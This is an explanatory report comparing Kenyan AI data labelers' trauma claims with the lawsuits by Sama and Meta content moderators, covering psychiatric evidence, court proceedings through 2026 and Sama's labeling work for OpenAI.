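Kanyugi does not seem to have compared labelers with Facebook's moderators in any published interview. Journalist Daxia Rojas makes the comparison in AFP's October 2025 report, noting that other low-paid contractors had complained about disturbing content before, such as Meta's moderators, who have sued in Kenya, Ghana and Spain. When it launched, the DLA told Computer Weekly that many labelers suffer "content moderation trauma" from graphic images, but the article does not credit the phrase to Kanyugi. He did use the phrase "modern slavery" with AFP, an accusation the moderators also make in court, but he was describing Remotasks' pay.

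In Nairobi, data labelers and content moderators overlap. An article that Digital Humanities Now reposted says many people do both jobs or switch between them. Fairwork (2025) found that many of the workers suing Sama, Meta and their competitors now belong to groups such as the DLA. Some of what Kanyugi says about labelers in general may therefore come from people who were also moderators.

### Who said what on 60 Minutes

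*60 Minutes* interviewed both Sama and Remotasks workers for its November 2024 report, so the two groups are easy to confuse. The three people who talked about graphic material, Naftali Wambalo, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan and Nathan Nkunzimana, had all worked for Sama. Wambalo told CBS News that he "looked at people being slaughtered" and that the pornography he had to watch had made him hate sex. Gebrekidan thought Sama had hired her as a translator, but she reviewed pictures of dismembered bodies and drone attack victims. Nkunzimana said a psychiatric evaluation had found the whole group "thoroughly sick". Kanyugi appeared with the Remotasks workers, and CBS News quotes him only on accounts closed before payday.

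Wambalo's job is hard to classify as either labeling or moderation. According to CBS News, he drew boxes around objects in pictures and also trained AI to recognize pornography, hate speech and violence on social media. Both tasks are labeling, but he is suing as a former content moderator. He may have done both jobs, or the same decisions may have served both purposes, since a developer can use a moderator's decision about a post as a training example.

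### What the moderators complain of

The moderators say they reviewed graphic content for eight and sometimes ten hours a day, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*, Nkunzimana recalls that overwhelmed colleagues would scream or cry.

They also had to work fast. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, reports that Sama's workers at first had 70 seconds to review an item and later only 50. In that time they had to read it, look for violations, decide and apply a label. A moderator working eight hours without breaks would review about 410 items at 70 seconds each, or 576 at 50 seconds. Not all of these would have been disturbing, but moderators could not know in advance which ones would be.

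Sama told CBS News that "fully-licensed professionals" provided counseling. The workers called it woefully inadequate, and Wambalo said they wanted psychiatrists and psychologists who understood what they were going through. Sama's reply doesn't show that the counseling was adequate, because a licensed counselor may have no training in trauma or may have time for only a few short sessions. The counselors' qualifications and appointment records would be much better evidence, but Sama does not appear to have published them. Odongo puts each moderator's medical cover at around 50,000 shillings, or a little under $400. He also reports that many moderators had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept them from telling a therapist what was causing their symptoms, much as Kinyua describes.

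Workers also told Fairwork that Sama's compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time. Fairwork interviewed mostly current and recent staff after Sama had stopped doing moderation, so this is evidence about labelers rather than the moderators who are suing.

Meta says its contracts with outsourcing firms set out its expectations for counseling, training and pay. According to eNCA, it told AFP in 2023 that subcontractors had to offer psychological support around the clock. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Meta also says moderators can set their review tool to blur graphic content or show it in black and white. Blurring may well help moderators, who can often recognize a beheading without seeing it sharply, but it would be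 little use to a labeler tracing a wound.

### Kanyanya's psychiatric reports

The moderators have medical evidence, which Kanyugi's account lacks. Dr Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who runs the mental health department at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions, including generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Their lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. Odongo reports that 81% of those assessed had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and that at least 40 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. Kanyanya concluded that their work was the main cause.

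According to Stockwell, 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered to be assessed by Kanyanya. In his affidavit, Kanyanya says they had stopped moderating about a year earlier and that many were still in a "precarious emotional state". Press reports don't identify the questionnaire or interview he used, so it is unclear where he set the threshold between moderate and severe.

If the diagnoses are right, about 117 of the 144 volunteers (81%) had severe PTSD. The volunteers may have been sicker than the claimants who stayed away, but even if the other 41 claimants were all healthy, 63% of the whole group would have severe PTSD.

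Conclusions about moderators who didn't sue are much harder to draw. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, says Sama made 260 moderators redundant in 2023, and others, such as Daniel Motaung, had already left. Badly affected moderators had more reason to sue, so the claimants are probably not typical.

The diagnoses also need caution. A psychiatrist depends heavily on what patients report, and these patients were seeking 50 million shillings each for mental distress. A court would want a second psychiatrist to examine them, though that doesn't mean they exaggerated. They had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants who risked losing their right to stay in Kenya. Kanyanya could have separated these pressures from the effect of the content more easily by also assessing people who labeled harmless pictures at Sama and lost their jobs in similar circumstances. Because he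 assessed only claimants, 81% is not a rate for all moderators. PTSD was rare among the moderators in the small Seattle study, but they were much better paid.

Some of the symptoms are hard to blame on redundancy. Four moderators developed trypophobia, a fear of clustered holes or bumps, after seeing holes in decomposing bodies. One woman traced hers to a picture of maggots crawling out of a dead person's hand. Another moderator's medical record describes frequent nightmares about the content. Compared with the 81% figure, these details are better evidence that the material itself did harm. They also make it more plausible that photographs of the dead could harm labelers too.

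### From Motaung's suit to November 2026

Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022. He said he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts had not warned him. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking* (2022).

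In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran for it in Nairobi. Conflict of Laws reports that 183 moderators sued in March over unfair dismissal and accused Meta of telling its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) says the case began with 43 moderators, while other reports mention 185 or 187. Some people probably joined later. Atieno and colleagues also report that an outsourcing company working for Meta took its problem to Kenya's president after being sued.

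Meta first argued that a Kenyan court could not try it, because it had no business in the country and did not employ the moderators directly. The labour court rejected this in both cases in early 2023. It also ordered Meta and Sama to provide the moderators with proper psychiatric and psychological care. In August the parties agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, and gave themselves 21 days, according to Africanews (2023). The talks failed in October.

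Meta lost both its appeals on 20 September 2024. MyJoyOnline quotes the Court of Appeal's finding that they were "devoid of merit". The judges decided that Meta could be sued in Kenya but did not rule on whether it had harmed anyone.

The moderators then amended their petition. Besides the 50 million shillings for mental distress, each is asking for 20 million for unfair labour practices and 10 million for discrimination, because they say moderators elsewhere earned more. The Citizen puts the total claim at 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024), which was published before the amendment, gives a figure eight times as high.

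Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings. Wambalo said the delay was more than "a procedural setback", as quoted in allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Another petitioner, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family.

In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*. The moderators dispute her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also summoned people who had given statements for Sama and the occupational safety authorities, and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. The two cases now run together. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators'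 lawyer, said the order allowed full hearings to go ahead.

No judgment on the moderators' injuries had been reported by November 2026, four and a half years after Motaung sued. Ngugi (2026) reported that month in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

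### The separate suit by 30 workers

In a separate case reported in August 2026, another 30 former workers are suing Meta and Sama. The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* says they want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, but 30 times 100 million is 3 billion.

Odongo mixes this suit with the older one. He begins with the allegations of the 30 workers but then cites Kanyanya's diagnoses, which come from the case of the 185. He also writes that almost 190 moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, but that sum almost certainly comes from the newer suit. Split among 190 people, it would be about 19 million each, far less than the older group is demanding for mental distress alone. His figures of 70 and 50 seconds are harder to attribute to either suit, because he doesn't make clear which workers the underlying documents describe.

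### Labelers and moderators compared

The table sets what Kanyugi says about labelers beside what the moderators say about Sama.

| | Labelers in Kanyugi's account | Moderators suing Sama and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Photographs of corpses, wounds and crime scenes | Images and videos of murder, suicide, sexual violence and child abuse |
| Time per item | No figure given | 70 seconds, later 50 |
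| Employer | Not named for the crime-scene work | Sama, with Meta as the client |
| Counselors | No mental-health support, he says | Counselors available, but inadequate, they say |
| Medical evidence | None published | Kanyanya's reports on 144 claimants |
| Route to court | DLA considering action against Remotasks over pay | Cases against both companies since 2022 |

If outlining the wounds in one photograph took ten minutes, a labeler would finish 48 photographs in eight hours, compared with a moderator's 576 items. No study has compared the effects of the two kinds of exposure. Moderators also watched videos, which can include screams and show a person dying. AlgorithmWatch reports that some moderators feared for their safety and their families' when posts concerned their own communities. A labeler working on an anonymous photograph is less likely to have that fear.

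Sama's reply about licensed professionals doesn't address Kanyugi's complaint that labelers got no support. Evidence against Sama's counselors also wouldn't show that Remotasks or CloudFactory failed to provide support.

In court, the biggest difference is probably how easily the employer can be identified. The moderators worked at a known site for a known client, so their lawyers can demand contracts, shift records and testimony from named managers. A labeler who worked from home through a platform would have to find out whom to sue, then show that she was more than an independent contractor. Even if the moderators win, she could not simply rely on their evidence about how Meta and Sama ran the hub.

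### Sama's labeling for OpenAI

Sama's work for OpenAI is closer to what Kanyugi describes, because the workers were labeling deeply disturbing training data. According to a TIME report reposted by Nexa Center, OpenAI wanted a detector that could recognize abusive text and stop ChatGPT from repeating it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of short passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Workers read and sorted the passages into categories, and the detector learned from their labels.

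In 2023 some of these workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama. They said they had received no psychosocial support during the contract and had developed PTSD, depression, anxiety and other illnesses, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. OpenAI acknowledged the "challenging work" and said it shared its ethical and wellness standards with its annotators, but did not respond to the claims about illness and lack of support.

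Condia names Mophat Okinyi among the four men who filed the petition. He is apparently the same Okinyi who later collected the accounts of Remotasks workers. The petitioners also complained that their contracts had not described the job properly.

The petitioners' complaint about support is almost the same as Kanyugi's, and they can name both their employer and the client. Their case shows that labelers have reported serious harm from training data without moderating live posts. But they worked mainly with text, and categorizing a passage is different from tracing a wound. Their illnesses are also self-reported in a petition, with no published psychiatric reports like Kanyanya's to support them.

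### The end of Meta's contract with Sama

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, according to Fairwork, but continued to label data for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended the labeling contract, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes much of the work as data annotation, including labeling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Most of the dismissed workers were probably labelers, though Odongo calls them content moderators.

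Annepeace Alwala, Sama's country lead, said the company would offer them counseling and help with the transition. TechCabal doesn't report how long the counseling would last. The DLA met many workers who planned to switch to other platforms or leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves. WageIndicator reports that some workers had turned to substance abuse to cope.
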